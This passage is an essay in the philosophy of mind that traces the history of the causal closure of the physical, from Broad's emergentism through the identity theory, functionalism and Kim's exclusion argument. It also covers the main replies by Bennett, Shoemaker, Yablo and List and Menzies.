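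Broad meant that such deductions are impossible in principle, not just too hard for human beings. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and can see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry works like a clock, the archangel can deduce from the structure of atoms that nitrogen and hydrogen will combine, that the resulting ammonia has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves easily in water. If chemistry is emergent, he can deduce none of this without observing a sample. Broad thought that in either case the archangel could not deduce what ammonia smells like. He could predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but he could not know that a smell would accompany them.

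Broad called laws that connect one level of complexity with the next in this way "trans-ordinal". He also held that energy is conserved at every level, so emergent powers, like the lawful mental force proposed in the nineteenth century, would not change the total energy.

Trans-ordinal laws that affect how matter moves would conflict with closure on some wordings of the principle. If Broad's view applies to living bodies, the motion of an atom in the arm of someone reaching for water may depend partly on laws that operate only in such bodies. The same physical arrangement would always produce the same motion, so one could call the arrangement a sufficient physical cause, but it would be sufficient only given the trans-ordinal laws. Someone who applied the laws of lifeless matter would predict the wrong motion. To exclude this possibility, closure has to be a claim about laws as well as causes.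 Spurrett (1999), in *The Completeness of Physics*, words it that way, saying that physical effects have physical ancestries that fix their likelihoods "given purely physical laws". Even this version is compatible with an emergent quality that affects nothing, as the smell of ammonia might be.

### Chemical bonds and nerve impulses

Broad accepted that atoms very probably consist of charged particles, and that chemistry might seem emergent only because nobody understood atomic structure well enough. Two years after his book appeared, Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new quantum mechanics to a pair of hydrogen atoms. They included only the electrical attraction and repulsion among the two nuclei and two electrons, and calculated the total energy at different distances between the atoms.

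The result depends on the electrons' spins, a quantum property that can take two values. If the spins are opposite, the energy falls as the atoms approach, reaches a minimum and then rises steeply, so the atoms settle at that minimum and form a molecule. If the spins are the same, the energy only rises and the atoms repel each other. Early versions of the calculation gave roughly two-thirds of the measured strength of the bond. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge came within about one per cent.

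None of them had to add a chemical force. The quantum rule for combining particles is the same in a molecule as in a single atom, so it is a general law of composition of the kind that Broad believed chemistry lacked. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac declared that the laws underlying all of chemistry were now known (quoted in Hendry, *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation*).

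According to Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, nobody can strictly derive a molecule's structure from quantum mechanics. This is because molecules such as ethanol (drinking alcohol) and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms in different arrangements, yet their full quantum descriptions begin with the same expression for the energy. Philosophers of chemistry still argue about what follows from this. But Broad's example had helped emergentists because chemical combination seemed to have no physical explanation, and after 1927 quantum mechanics provided one.

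Nerves took longer to explain. In 1849 Helmholtz measured the speed of the impulse in a frog's nerve at about 25 to 38 metres a second, but physiologists did not agree on what the impulse was. *Conduction in cardiac tissue* recounts that many biophysicists in the 1930s still thought a chemical wave carried it and the electrical changes were a by-product. In 1939 Alan Hodgkin produced convincing evidence that electric currents carried the impulse. After the war he and Andrew Huxley, a grandson of T. H. Huxley, set out to explain it quantitatively.

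They worked on a nerve fibre of the squid that is wide enough to hold an electrode. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* describes their method, called the voltage clamp. The experimenter suddenly changes the voltage across the fibre's membrane and then holds it constant. The current needed to hold it there shows how much charge is crossing the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley separated the part of this current that sodium ions carry from the part that potassium ions carry, and measured how each part changes with voltage and time. They put the results into an equation for the total current I through a patch of membrane:

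I = C dV/dt + g_K(V − V_K) + g_Na(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

V is the voltage, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium, and a small leak of other ions. In each term, the conductance g measures how easily those ions cross the membrane, and the bracket measures how far the voltage is from the value at which their net flow would stop. The impulse occurs because the sodium and potassium conductances depend on voltage and time. A small rise in voltage lets sodium in, which raises the voltage further and lets in more sodium. Within about a millisecond the sodium flow shuts down, and potassium flows out and restores the original voltage.

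The measurements were made with the fibre's voltage held fixed, which prevents any impulse from travelling along it. In *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) tested their equations in a different situation by letting the voltage vary freely, and obtained an impulse of the right shape. As in real nerves, the impulse had a threshold and was followed by a brief period in which the fibre could not easily fire again. Its calculated speed was 18.8 metres a second, compared with 21.2 in a real fibre.

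Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted the conductances to their data without knowing what in the membrane let the ions through, and *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that their papers never mention ion channels. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed in 1976 that the channels exist, and Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised one in 1998, as *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* reports. The channels are proteins that open and close in response to voltage.

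A believer in mental forces could answer that the squid's fibre lay in a laboratory dish, where no mind could act on it. Broad had warned that laws found outside living bodies might not hold inside them. The calculated speed was also off by about a tenth, so the result does not rule out a small extra influence. The work is strong evidence that a nerve impulse needs no special force, but weaker evidence that no such force ever affects one in a living brain.

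### Why emergentism declined

The most influential account of the emergentists' decline is Brian McLaughlin's "The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism" (1992). McLaughlin interprets them as believing in "configurational forces", which appear only when particles form certain arrangements. He thinks the idea is coherent and that such forces could have existed, but that they do not. He wrote that "advances in science, not philosophical criticism, led to the fall of British Emergentism", and he gives most of the credit to quantum mechanics, which arrived just after Broad's book.

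Hilbert and Sartenaer argue in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* that this is historically wrong. Philosophers attacked emergentism throughout the 1920s and 1930s. In 1926 Stephen Pepper argued that emergent properties add nothing if they depend fully on their physical basis, and that the view turns into dualism if they don't. Other critics asked why the laws of motion should be any easier to know without experiment than the laws of chemistry. Samuel Alexander had asked investigators to accept emergent qualities with "natural piety" because he thought they could not be explained. The logical empiricists, who wanted a unified science free of metaphysics and soon dominated the subject, disliked this attitude.

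Hilbert and Sartenaer also found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. Several authors welcomed quantum mechanics as support for emergentism. Niels Bohr, whose model of the atom McLaughlin cites, wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. Herbert Feigl, one of the two authors McLaughlin names in support, called the reduction of biology to quantum physics a risky and speculative guess.

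This is a good case against McLaughlin's explanation of why philosophers lost interest in emergentism, but not against his claim that it is false, which Hilbert and Sartenaer deliberately leave aside. Philosophers may have abandoned the view for poor reasons before the best evidence against it arrived. A later paper by Hilbert and Sartenaer, *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism* (2026), also uses the work of Conwy Lloyd Morgan to question whether the emergentism that philosophers discuss today is faithful to its origins.

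### Papineau on the rise of physicalism

The word "physicalism" is older than the doctrine it now stands for. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath coined it in the early 1930s for a principle of method rather than a theory about what exists. Symons (2025) explains in *Neurath's Physicalism* that Neurath wanted scientists in different fields to share a common language about things so that they could work together.

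Arguments that minds are physical began to appear regularly in the 1950s. In *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001), Papineau attributes the timing to a change in science. The argument from closure is short and simple, but it could persuade few people while mainstream scientists still accepted vital and mental forces. By the middle of the century most scientists had given these forces up. In an interview with 3:16am, Papineau says that philosophers such as Feigl, Smart, Putnam, Davidson and Lewis then quickly concluded that minds are physical. If he is right, physicalism is more than a fashion or an unargued commitment.

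Papineau's history is open to dispute. A blog post, *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, praises his article but calls its history quick and in places speculative, and asks whether historians would confirm it. Materialism is much older than the physiological evidence. Melnyk, in *From Materialism to Physicalism*, quotes Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in 1770 that the universe contains only matter and motion. Papineau can answer that a few early believers do not count against his explanation of why the view became common. Melnyk also credits the contemporary rise of physicalism to papers from 1974 and 1975, some twenty years after Papineau's turning point. But Melnyk means a doctrine about everything, while the papers of the 1950s mostly concerned the mind.

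Feigl's caution is harder to explain. In 1958 he was among the first to argue explicitly from closure, yet his remark about a speculative guess comes from the same year. He apparently regarded closure as a reasonable bet. The logical empiricists' enthusiasm for a unified science may have made it attractive to him and others before the evidence was strong.

Papineau also argues that the evidence now justifies closure, whatever persuaded philosophers at the time. In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb identifies two arguments in Papineau's article. The first, about forces in general, is that physicists have repeatedly found that apparently special forces reduce to a small stock of basic forces that conserve energy, so mental forces, if there are any, probably do too. The second, from physiology, is that any special forces in living bodies should have shown some sign of their presence, but detailed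 research on nerves and on the chemistry of heredity has found only familiar physical forces.

This second argument uses a failure to find something as evidence that it does not exist, and such inferences are sometimes bad. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, give the example of someone who has never seen bats in the cellar but has only gone down there by day. Physiologists might likewise have looked in the wrong place. Montero and Papineau answer that no other kind of investigation has found separate mental causes either. They also consider the objection that people are aware of their own mental causes, as when thirst makes them drink. They reply that this may be so, but the experience does not show that the cause is something over and above the physical.

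Papineau (1993) argues in *Philosophical Naturalism* that if mental causes filled gaps in physics, physicists would not need expensive particle accelerators to produce effects that their theories cannot explain. They could find plenty by looking inside people's heads. This argument is persuasive for large effects, but a small effect in a living brain would be much harder to notice, because nobody can calculate what the brain should do without it.

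Gibb objects that the conservation laws and the absence of mental energy would not together establish closure. A mind might redistribute the energy already in the brain without adding any, and she notes that Broad suggested something similar. Or it might contribute to physical effects without adding or redistributing energy. Physiological evidence partly counters her objection, because a mind that redistributed energy would still make nerve cells behave in ways their physical surroundings did not account for.

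### Danglers, causal roles and strict laws

The philosophers Papineau named used closure in different ways, and not all of them stated it. Feigl used the phrase "nomological danglers", where "nomological" means having to do with laws. Suppose a special law connects a certain brain state with the feeling of thirst, and the feeling has no effects. Scientists would never need this law to explain anything else, so it would hang loose from the rest of science. Broad's law about the smell of ammonia could be such a dangler.

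J. J. C. Smart built an argument on the idea in 1959. He assumed that physical processes in the brain and body are enough to explain what people do. If sensations were separate from brain processes, they would explain nothing about behaviour, and science would need many extra laws to say which sensation goes with which brain process. He concluded that we should prefer a theory that identifies sensations with brain processes, because it explains the same behaviour without the extra laws. Smart compared this identity with the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge, which nobody could have learned from the meaning of the word "lightning".

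Smart assumes closure from the start. If thirst exerted a force of its own on nerve cells, the laws about thirst would help to explain behaviour and so would not dangle. His argument does not require mental events to have physical effects, so it also applies to epiphenomenalism, unlike the argument from the four conflicting claims. But simplicity is a reason to prefer the identity theory only if that theory leaves nothing out, and epiphenomenalists believe it leaves out what thirst feels like.

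David Lewis in 1966 and David Armstrong in 1968 argued that mental words define states by their typical causes and effects. "Thirst", for example, means the state that lack of water typically produces and that typically makes people look for a drink. If scientists find that a certain pattern of brain activity has this cause and this effect, then that activity is thirst, and no appeal to simplicity is necessary. Similarly, if "the burglar" means whoever broke the window and took the silver, and the police discover that the gardener did both, they do not need a further argument that the gardener is the burglar.

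A dualist can accept this account of what "thirst" means. If a non-physical state turned out to play the role, the same reasoning would show that thirst is non-physical. Closure is the reason to expect that a physical state plays the role, since whatever makes the arm move must be among the physical causes of the movement. Armstrong later wrote that the cause of all human movements "lies solely in physical processes working solely according to the laws of physics" (quoted in Spurrett).

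Donald Davidson's argument of 1970 uses three premises that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are caused by them.
2. Where one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events.
3. There are no strict laws about mental events described in mental terms.

A strict law has no exceptions and no "other things being equal" clause. Davidson holds the third premise because we interpret people's thoughts partly by asking what it would be rational for them to think, and physics has nothing that corresponds to this standard. Suppose a desire for water causes an arm to move. A strict law must cover the two events, and because it cannot describe the desire as a desire, it must describe it in physical terms. The desire therefore has a physical description, which for Davidson makes it a physical event. He called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because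 every mental event that interacts with the physical world is a physical event, and it is anomalous because no strict laws cover such events under their mental descriptions.

Philosophers disagree about whether Davidson needs closure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau argues that Davidson needs it, as Smart, Lewis and Armstrong also do. Without closure, some of the matter in a person's arm might move because of a separate mental cause. Davidson wrote that physical theory promises to provide "a comprehensive closed system".

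Steven Yalowitz argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Closure of the Physical in the Argument for Monism* that Davidson's argument is better without causal closure. If Davidson assumes closure, then a desire that moves an arm must either be physical or overdetermine the movement, before he has said anything about strict laws. The rest of his argument would then refute only dualists who accept routine overdetermination, and not interactionists who reject closure, as Descartes did. Without closure, the argument works against any dualist who accepts its three premises. Yalowitz also shows that these premises do not entail closure, because they concern only mental events and so allow some physical events to have biological causes that are not physical.

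Yalowitz concedes that closure seems to play some part in Davidson's derivation, because it allows Davidson to say that the strict law must be physical. Davidson could avoid relying on closure here by counting everything that is not mental as physical, but then the third premise would need something like closure. Many people in the nineteenth century would have rejected that premise, because they believed in mental forces that obey strict laws. Considerations about rationality might persuade them that these laws could not mention beliefs and desires. It is less clear why such considerations would rule out a strict law about a pain or a feeling of thirst. For these sensations, the evidence from physiology seems more useful to Davidson than his own argument.

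### Multiple realisation

In 1958 Hilary Putnam and Paul Oppenheim appealed explicitly to closure in an essay on the unity of science. In 1967 Putnam published what became the standard objection to the identity theory. If pain is a kind of brain state, he argued, then every creature in pain must be in that physical state, and no creature can be in that state without pain. This must hold for mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and for any life on other planets. An octopus's nervous system is very different from a human's. If an octopus and a human can both be hungry, but the physical states involved are different, then hunger is not identical to either state, and this one example would be enough to refute the theory.

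Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which a creature is in when something inside it plays the right role in connecting perception, behaviour and other mental states. He drew a comparison with a computing machine, whose program can run on different kinds of hardware. Lewis identified pain with the state that plays the role, whereas most functionalists identify it with the property of having some state or other that plays the role. Papineau calls this a second-order property, and creatures with very different insides can share it.

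Lewis replied in 1969 that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses, just as the winning number can differ between lotteries. This preserves a limited identity theory. On this view, though, something plays the same role in both humans and octopuses when they are in pain, and functionalists wanted to call that shared feature pain. Most physicalists came to think, especially after a 1974 paper by Jerry Fodor, that few if any of the properties studied in psychology and biology match physical properties one to one. On the question of how common multiple realisation is, Melnyk cites empirical work in favour of it by Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett, and a 2016 warning by Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro against exaggerating its extent.

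Multiple realisation does not show that minds are physical. A dualist could use the argument too, and functionalism would allow a soul to play the role of pain. Closure gave physicalists a reason to think that physical states play these roles in every actual case. Combining multiple realisation with closure produced non-reductive physicalism. Davidson had reached a related position by another route. He identified particular mental events with physical events but held that no strict laws connect mental kinds with physical kinds.

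Non-reductive physicalists still had to explain how thirst moves the arm. Papineau suggests understanding causation generously, so that a property counts as causing whatever its physical basis causes, provided the basis guarantees that the property is present. From 1989 onwards, Jaegwon Kim argued that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for a distinct mental property.

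## Kim's exclusion argument and the replies, from 1989

In 1991, Kim challenged non-reductive physicalists by asking, given that every physical event has a physical cause, "how is a mental cause ..." (quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*).

In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim (2005) says that giving up Descartes's souls does not solve the problem of mental causation, because the problem now comes from physicalism itself. He thinks that losing mental causation would take away both agency, which determinism threatens, and knowledge, which scepticism threatens. People can act only if their beliefs and desires move their limbs, and they learn about the world through perception, memory and reasoning, which are all causal processes.

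### The argument in steps

Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, sets out the argument with four symbols. M is a feeling of thirst, and M* is the decision to fetch a glass of water. P is the brain state the thirst depends on, and P* is the brain state the decision depends on.

1. The thirst (M) causes the decision (M*). This is the ordinary belief that Kim wants to test.
2. The decision depends on P*, and P* guarantees that the decision occurs.
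3. So the thirst can cause the decision only by causing P*.
4. P* is a physical event with a cause, so it has a sufficient physical cause at the time of the thirst. The obvious candidate is P.
5. The thirst is not identical to P.
6. The thirst and P do not overdetermine P* in the way that two bullets can overdetermine a death.
7. If an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, unless the two overdetermine it.
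8. So the thirst does not cause P*, and therefore does not cause the decision.

Step 4 uses closure. Step 5 makes the position non-reductive, and step 6 rules out overdetermination. Step 7 is Kim's exclusion principle, which he thought was very nearly true by definition.

The reason for step 3 is that once P* occurs, the decision occurs too, whatever happened beforehand. Anything that produces the decision must therefore work through the brain, just as a person takes an aspirin to get rid of a headache. Block accepts this step.

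Step 4 needs some care because Kim's wording of closure requires only that a physical event with a cause at some time has a physical cause at that time, while the exclusion principle applies only to sufficient causes. Closure also doesn't identify P as the cause. Menzies (2015), in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, gives physicalists a reason to accept P as a sufficient cause. If P were not sufficient for the effect, thirst that depended on P would not reliably lead to the effect either.

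The exclusion principle does not favour physical causes over mental ones, so by itself it would equally allow the thirst to exclude P. Closure favours P, because if the thirst excluded P and every other physical cause, P* would have no physical cause.

In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo uses a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel to show why the principle is attractive. A twelve-year-old boy stands in a cupola at dawn and gives orders. The courthouse clock booms, the birds fly up and the sun rises, and he believes he made it all happen. We think he is wrong because the cogwheels were already enough to make the clock boom. But brain states were also enough to make his finger point at the sun, so the same reasoning seems to show that his decision to point did nothing.

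### What Kim concluded

Kim thought the thirst can keep its effects only if step 5 is false. In 1993 he wrote that the only solution seemed to lie "in some form of reductionism" (quoted in Liu 2001). If the thirst is P, nothing excludes it. Like Lewis, Kim would define a mental state by its causal role and identify it with whatever physical state plays that role, even if that state differs between humans and octopuses.

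Kim thought this method would work for beliefs and desires but not for the felt quality of experience. Two people could behave exactly alike even if ripe tomatoes looked to one of them the way grass looks to the other. Defining experience by its causes and effects would therefore leave out how things look. If felt qualities do not reduce to anything physical, the exclusion argument applies to them, and they have no physical effects. Kim called them a "mental residue". On his view, a thirsty person's desire for water can move their arm, but the way the thirst feels cannot.

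Kim tried to limit how much of the mind his argument left without effects. He thought similarities and differences between experiences were reducible and could have effects, because they show up in behaviour. A driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones, for example, needs the two colours to look different, but doesn't need either to look any particular way. Kim concluded that physicalism is not the whole truth but is near enough.

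Even so, leaving felt qualities out is a large concession, since Kim himself writes that they are perhaps the only things that ultimately matter to us. The review of *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he moves too quickly from the claim that these qualities have no functional definition to the claim that physicalism is false of them. They might depend on the physical in some weaker way that is still enough for physicalism. That would save physicalism about felt qualities, but they would still have no effects unless the exclusion argument fails.

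### Causal drainage

The argument does not rely on anything specific to minds. A hurricane depends on the motions of air molecules, which depend on the motions of smaller particles. If thirst causes nothing because a brain state is already enough, then the hurricane apparently causes nothing because the molecules are already enough. Block objects that causal powers would drain out of psychology, biology and chemistry until only the lowest level of physics caused anything.

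There may also be no lowest level. If matter divides without end and each level depends on the one below it, every cause would be excluded by one at a lower level, and nothing would cause anything. Kim recognized this problem in 1998, writing that causal powers "would drain away into a bottomless pit".

Block argues that this discredits the exclusion principle whether or not a lowest level exists. The Standard Model of particle physics has a lowest level, but many physicists expect a deeper theory to replace it, and the Nobel laureate Hans Dehmelt suggested that the levels may never end. We therefore don't know whether there is a lowest level, but we do know that cancer kills people. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer telling a court that his client's guilt depends on unfinished research in particle physics, a defense no court should accept. He adds that educated people once commonly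 thought matter was infinitely divisible, and that this assumption does not undermine the ordinary evidence that cancer causes death.

In one of his answers, Kim distinguishes levels from orders. A sleeping pill has a certain chemical property, and it also has the higher-order property of having some property or other that causes sleep. Both belong to the pill, so if the chemical property excludes the higher-order one, the causal power moves from one property of the pill to another and does not drain into its atoms. Block replies that this does not affect his version of the argument, which relies only on dependence, since the pill's chemical properties depend on its atoms.

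Kim gave a better answer in 2003. If having a certain chemical structure is the same thing as having atoms arranged in a certain way, then there is no separate lower-level property to be the cause instead. Identities therefore stop causal powers from draining down to lower levels, and Kim already wanted identities for beliefs and desires. But hurricanes come in countless arrangements of molecules, so Kim must either identify each kind of arrangement with a different property or find a property that all the arrangements share. On the first option, meteorologists who speak of what hurricanes do are not describing a single cause. On the second, if he allows the shared property to be a cause, non-reductive physicalists will ask him to allow the same for thirst.

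### Bennett's test

In 2003 Bennett proposed a test that makes precise how a mental cause and its physical basis differ from two bullets that would each have killed the victim. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second, and would still have happened had the second occurred without the first. Neither of these claims may be true merely because it describes something impossible.

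The two bullets pass easily. If one marksman had fired and the other had not, the victim would still have died, whichever of them it was. For thirst and P, the test requires these two claims to be true:

- If the thirst had occurred without P, the arm would still have moved.
- If P had occurred without the thirst, the arm would still have moved.

A physicalist believes that P guarantees the thirst, so on this view P cannot occur without it. On the usual account of counterfactuals, a conditional with an impossible antecedent is trivially true. A conditional that begins "if P had occurred without the thirst" is therefore true however it ends, like one that begins "if seven had been an even number", so it can't show what causes arm movements. As Menzies notes, this means that the thirst and P don't fit the pattern of standard overdetermination.

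On the dualist's view, by contrast, only a special law of nature connects P with the thirst, so P could have occurred without the thirst. Closure implies that the arm would still have moved, which makes the claim non-trivially true. Dualists who accept both closure and mental causes therefore seem to face real overdetermination, although List and Stoljar (2017) argue in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?* that dualists have a reply.

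Physicalists also disagree about what would have happened if the thirst had occurred without P. Kim argued against overdetermination that the thirst would then have caused a physical event with no physical cause, which would violate closure. Block replies that the thirst would probably have had a slightly different physical basis, so closure would still hold. In his example, Cain strangles Abel. If both men had eaten different food for ten years, with the same proteins and carbohydrates but different molecules, Cain would still have killed Abel, but their bodies would have contained other molecules.

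In reply, Kim agrees with Bennett that the thirst and P are not independent, but draws the opposite conclusion. His exclusion principle exempts only genuine overdetermination, so if the thirst and P do not overdetermine the movement, P excludes the thirst. Bennett infers from the same lack of overdetermination that the exclusion principle is false. Her test alone cannot settle which of them is right.

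The examples that make exclusion plausible support Bennett's position. The boy in the cupola has no influence on the clock, but his commands are also entirely separate from the cogwheels. The example therefore gives no reason to apply the exclusion principle when one cause depends wholly on the other.

Still, the test doesn't show that thirst causes anything. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck only at red targets, and it pecks at a crimson one. Being crimson guarantees being coloured, so the target's crimson and its colouredness don't overdetermine the pecking. But the pigeon didn't peck because the target was coloured, since it ignores blue targets. A non-reductive physicalist has to show that thirst causes behaviour in the way the target's redness causes the pecking, rather than being idle like its colouredness.

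### Shared powers

Sydney Shoemaker's reply, developed from 2001, starts from the powers that properties give to things. A crimson target can make the red-trained pigeon peck, and also a second pigeon that has learned to respond only to crimson. Being red gives a target only the first of these powers, so the powers of redness are a subset of the powers of crimson. Being coloured gives a target neither power, which explains why colouredness is not the cause.

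Shoemaker thinks mental and physical properties are related in the same way. P gives a person the power to reach for water and more specific powers, such as the power to produce an exact pattern on an electrode. Thirst gives only the first power. When the arm moves, the power responsible belongs to both the thirst and P. Shoemaker compares this to a firing squad in which only one marksman hits the victim. The salvo caused the death because it included that marksman's shot, so the salvo and the shot are not independent causes.

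The subset account makes thirst a cause of the movement without adding a force to the brain. Its success depends on whether the thirst and P share a single power or have two powers of the same kind. If they share one, only one power moves the arm. If the thirst has its own copy, two powers are each enough to move the arm, and overdetermination returns. A dualist could also accept copies, by supposing that a law of nature attaches a thirst to each P and gives it some of P's powers. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* argues that progress on whether the subset account leads to problematic overdetermination requires a serious look at the metaphysics of causation.

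Kim's defenders can object even if the power is the same. Kim held that a mental property inherits its causal powers from the physical property that realises it on each occasion. If every power of the thirst is already a power of P, they can say that P alone produces the effects we attribute to the thirst. Or they can say that a property with only physical powers is a physical property, in which case Shoemaker has reduced thirst. The first objection is weak, because the same reasoning would imply that the fatal shot killed no one, since it was part of a salvo. The second is more serious. Shoemaker can reply that the property is still distinct from P and from every other specific brain state, but then his disagreement with Kim is partly about what counts as reduction.

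### Proportional causes

Yablo argues that thirst has an advantage over P as the cause, because a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough in it to bring the effect about and nothing unnecessary. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, and a crimson target makes it peck, the target's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its being crimson. Naming the crimson as the cause would suggest that the pigeon would not have pecked at a scarlet target.

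He defines proportionality in terms of screening off. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. The target's being red screens off its being crimson, because the pigeon would still have pecked at a target that was red but not crimson. Being crimson is a more demanding version of being red, just as speeding home is a more demanding version of driving home. A cause is proportional if it screens off every more demanding version of itself and is not screened off by any less demanding version.

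Yablo thinks that brain states contain mental states in this sense. If a slightly different pattern of nerve firings would have realised the same pain and led to the same wince, then the pain screens off the exact brain state and is the more proportional cause. On his view, the general and the specific property can also both be relevant. For example, if a target's being red and round is enough to make a pigeon peck, nobody infers that its redness was irrelevant.

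*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that brain states are not related to mental states as crimson is to red. Specific versions of one property must exclude each other, so a surface that is crimson all over can't also be scarlet all over. The paper argues that the physical bases of a mental state need not exclude each other in this way. This counts against treating thirst as related to its physical bases as red is to its shades, though someone could accept proportionality without that comparison.

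The definition also has trouble with artificial properties. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, describes a pigeon that pecks at red targets and also at any target with a worm attached. Being red guarantees being "red or wormy". If the target had not been red but had still been red or wormy, it would have had a worm, and the pigeon would still have pecked. So "red or wormy" screens off redness, and redness is not proportional. Jäger proposes excluding such unnatural combinations. That is sensible, but it makes proportionality depend on a prior judgement about which properties are natural, and Kim's defenders may doubt that thirst would qualify if its physical bases have nothing in common.

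McDonnell (2016) argues against using proportionality to defend mental causation against the exclusion argument. One reason to doubt that causes must be proportional is that people often accept causes with unnecessary detail. If a pigeon pecks at a crimson target, it seems natural to say that the crimson target's appearance caused the pecking, even though any shade of red would have had the same effect. Proportionality may therefore make explanations better without being a requirement on causes.

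### A desire and its two realisers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn Yablo's idea into a test for causes. A property F makes a difference to an effect G if two conditions hold:

- F □→ G: if F were present, G would occur.
- ¬F □→ ¬G: if F were absent, G would not occur.

The box and arrow stand for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …", and ¬ means "not". Following David Lewis, they consider the possible situations where the first part of such a claim holds, and count the claim as true if the second part holds in all of those most like the actual situation.

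Their example of a medicine shows how to use the test to find the right amount of detail. Suppose that doses of 150 milligrams or more cure an illness and smaller doses do not, and a patient who took exactly 150 milligrams recovers. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference. "More than 50 milligrams" is too vague to be the cause, since 100 would have failed, and "exactly 150 milligrams" is too specific, since 200 would have worked.

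Suppose a person wants water and reaches for a glass. The desire could occur through either of two neural states, N1 or N2, and this time it occurs through N1. If N1 had not occurred, N2 would have, and the arm would still have moved. Without the desire, the arm would have stayed still. The desire therefore makes a difference to the movement, because the arm moves in all the nearest situations with the desire and in none of the nearest without it. N1 does not make a difference, because in the nearest situations without N1 the person is in N2 and still reaches.

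List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the mental cause excludes the physical one. But other versions of the story give different results.

| What N2 would have done | The nearest situations | Does the desire make a difference? | Does N1 make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the arm | Without N1, N2 would have occurred | Yes | No |
| Left the arm still | The situation with N2 is as near as the actual one | No | Yes |
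| Left the arm still | The situation with N2 is slightly further away, but nearer than any without the desire | Yes | Yes |
| Moved the arm | Without N1, the person would not have wanted water | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the physical state excludes the desire, as Kim thought it always would. In the third row, the desire and N1 are both causes. List and Menzies conclude that we cannot tell whether exclusion holds by reflecting on the meaning of "cause", because exclusion holds in some systems and not in others.

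They think the first row describes most mental causation. They cite research by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which recorded single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guesses. Very different sequences of firings can produce the same average rate, so a small change in the sequence would usually have changed neither the intention nor the movement.

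List and Menzies also argue that people expect causes to be robust in this way. In Lewis's example, someone gets a job because of a strong letter of recommendation, so a rival candidate moves to another city, marries there and has descendants, one of whom later dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived, and so would never have died. But people hesitate to say that the letter caused the death, because almost any small change along the way would have broken the connection.

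The fourth row shows a problem that Jäger found. Experimenters have a crimson disk and a blue one, and they happen to show the crimson disk to a pigeon that pecks only at red things. The pigeon pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue and the pigeon would not have pecked, so crimson passes the test. Yet the exact shade is no more relevant than it was when other red targets were available. The test is too sensitive to which alternatives happen to be nearby. Jäger also objects that List and Menzies, unlike Lewis, let other situations tie with the actual one for nearness but don't explain which ones. The difference between the second and third rows depends entirely on this.

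Jäger's own account adds a condition like Yablo's: the effect would not have occurred if a less specific version of the cause had occurred without the cause itself. This rules out the crimson as a cause even in the case of the two disks. It also makes the exclusion principle true again, but in a form that can let the desire exclude N1 rather than be excluded by it.

Kim replies that all such tests concern the wrong relation. He takes causation to be the production of one event by another, which he calls "a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". Even if the arm's movement depends on the desire, he would ask whether the desire or N1 produces it.

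List and Menzies reply that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose work he cites, explains what production is. If it only means that one event reliably guarantees another, it would count some things as causes that are not. A man who takes a contraceptive pill will not become pregnant, but the pill is not the reason. Menzies adds that Kim later suggested that production is something like a flow of energy or a transfer of momentum. If that is what "cause" means, Kim has ruled out non-physical causes by definition. If it is only a discovery about causes, it still does not separate relevant causes from irrelevant ones, because digesting the pill involves energy too.

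This is a fair criticism of production as a complete theory of causation. But Kim's defenders can reply that dependence has faults too, as the two disks show, and that a physicalist should want to know what moves the arm as well as what the movement depends on. Whether physics contains production, or causes of any kind, is a separate dispute. Weslake avoids part of this problem by asking about explanations. The exclusion principle then becomes the claim that a complete explanation in one set of terms rules out an explanation in another. This is much harder to believe, because a full account of the crimson target's effect on the pigeon's eyes doesn't make it wrong to explain the pecking by the target's redness.

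### Does a mental cause break closure?

Downwards exclusion may conflict with closure. If the desire makes the difference to the arm's movement and N1 does not, the movement may have no physical difference-making cause. Menzies accepts this and rejects the principle that every physical effect has such a cause.

Menzies's view is compatible with the standard version of closure, which concerns sufficient causes. N1 and the laws of nature still guarantee the movement, without any soul or special force. He objects that the argument for physicalism uses "cause" in two senses. If it means a sufficient cause, closure can be true but the argument is invalid, because N1 can be enough for the movement without ruling out the desire as a cause. If it means a difference-making cause, the argument is valid but closure is false.

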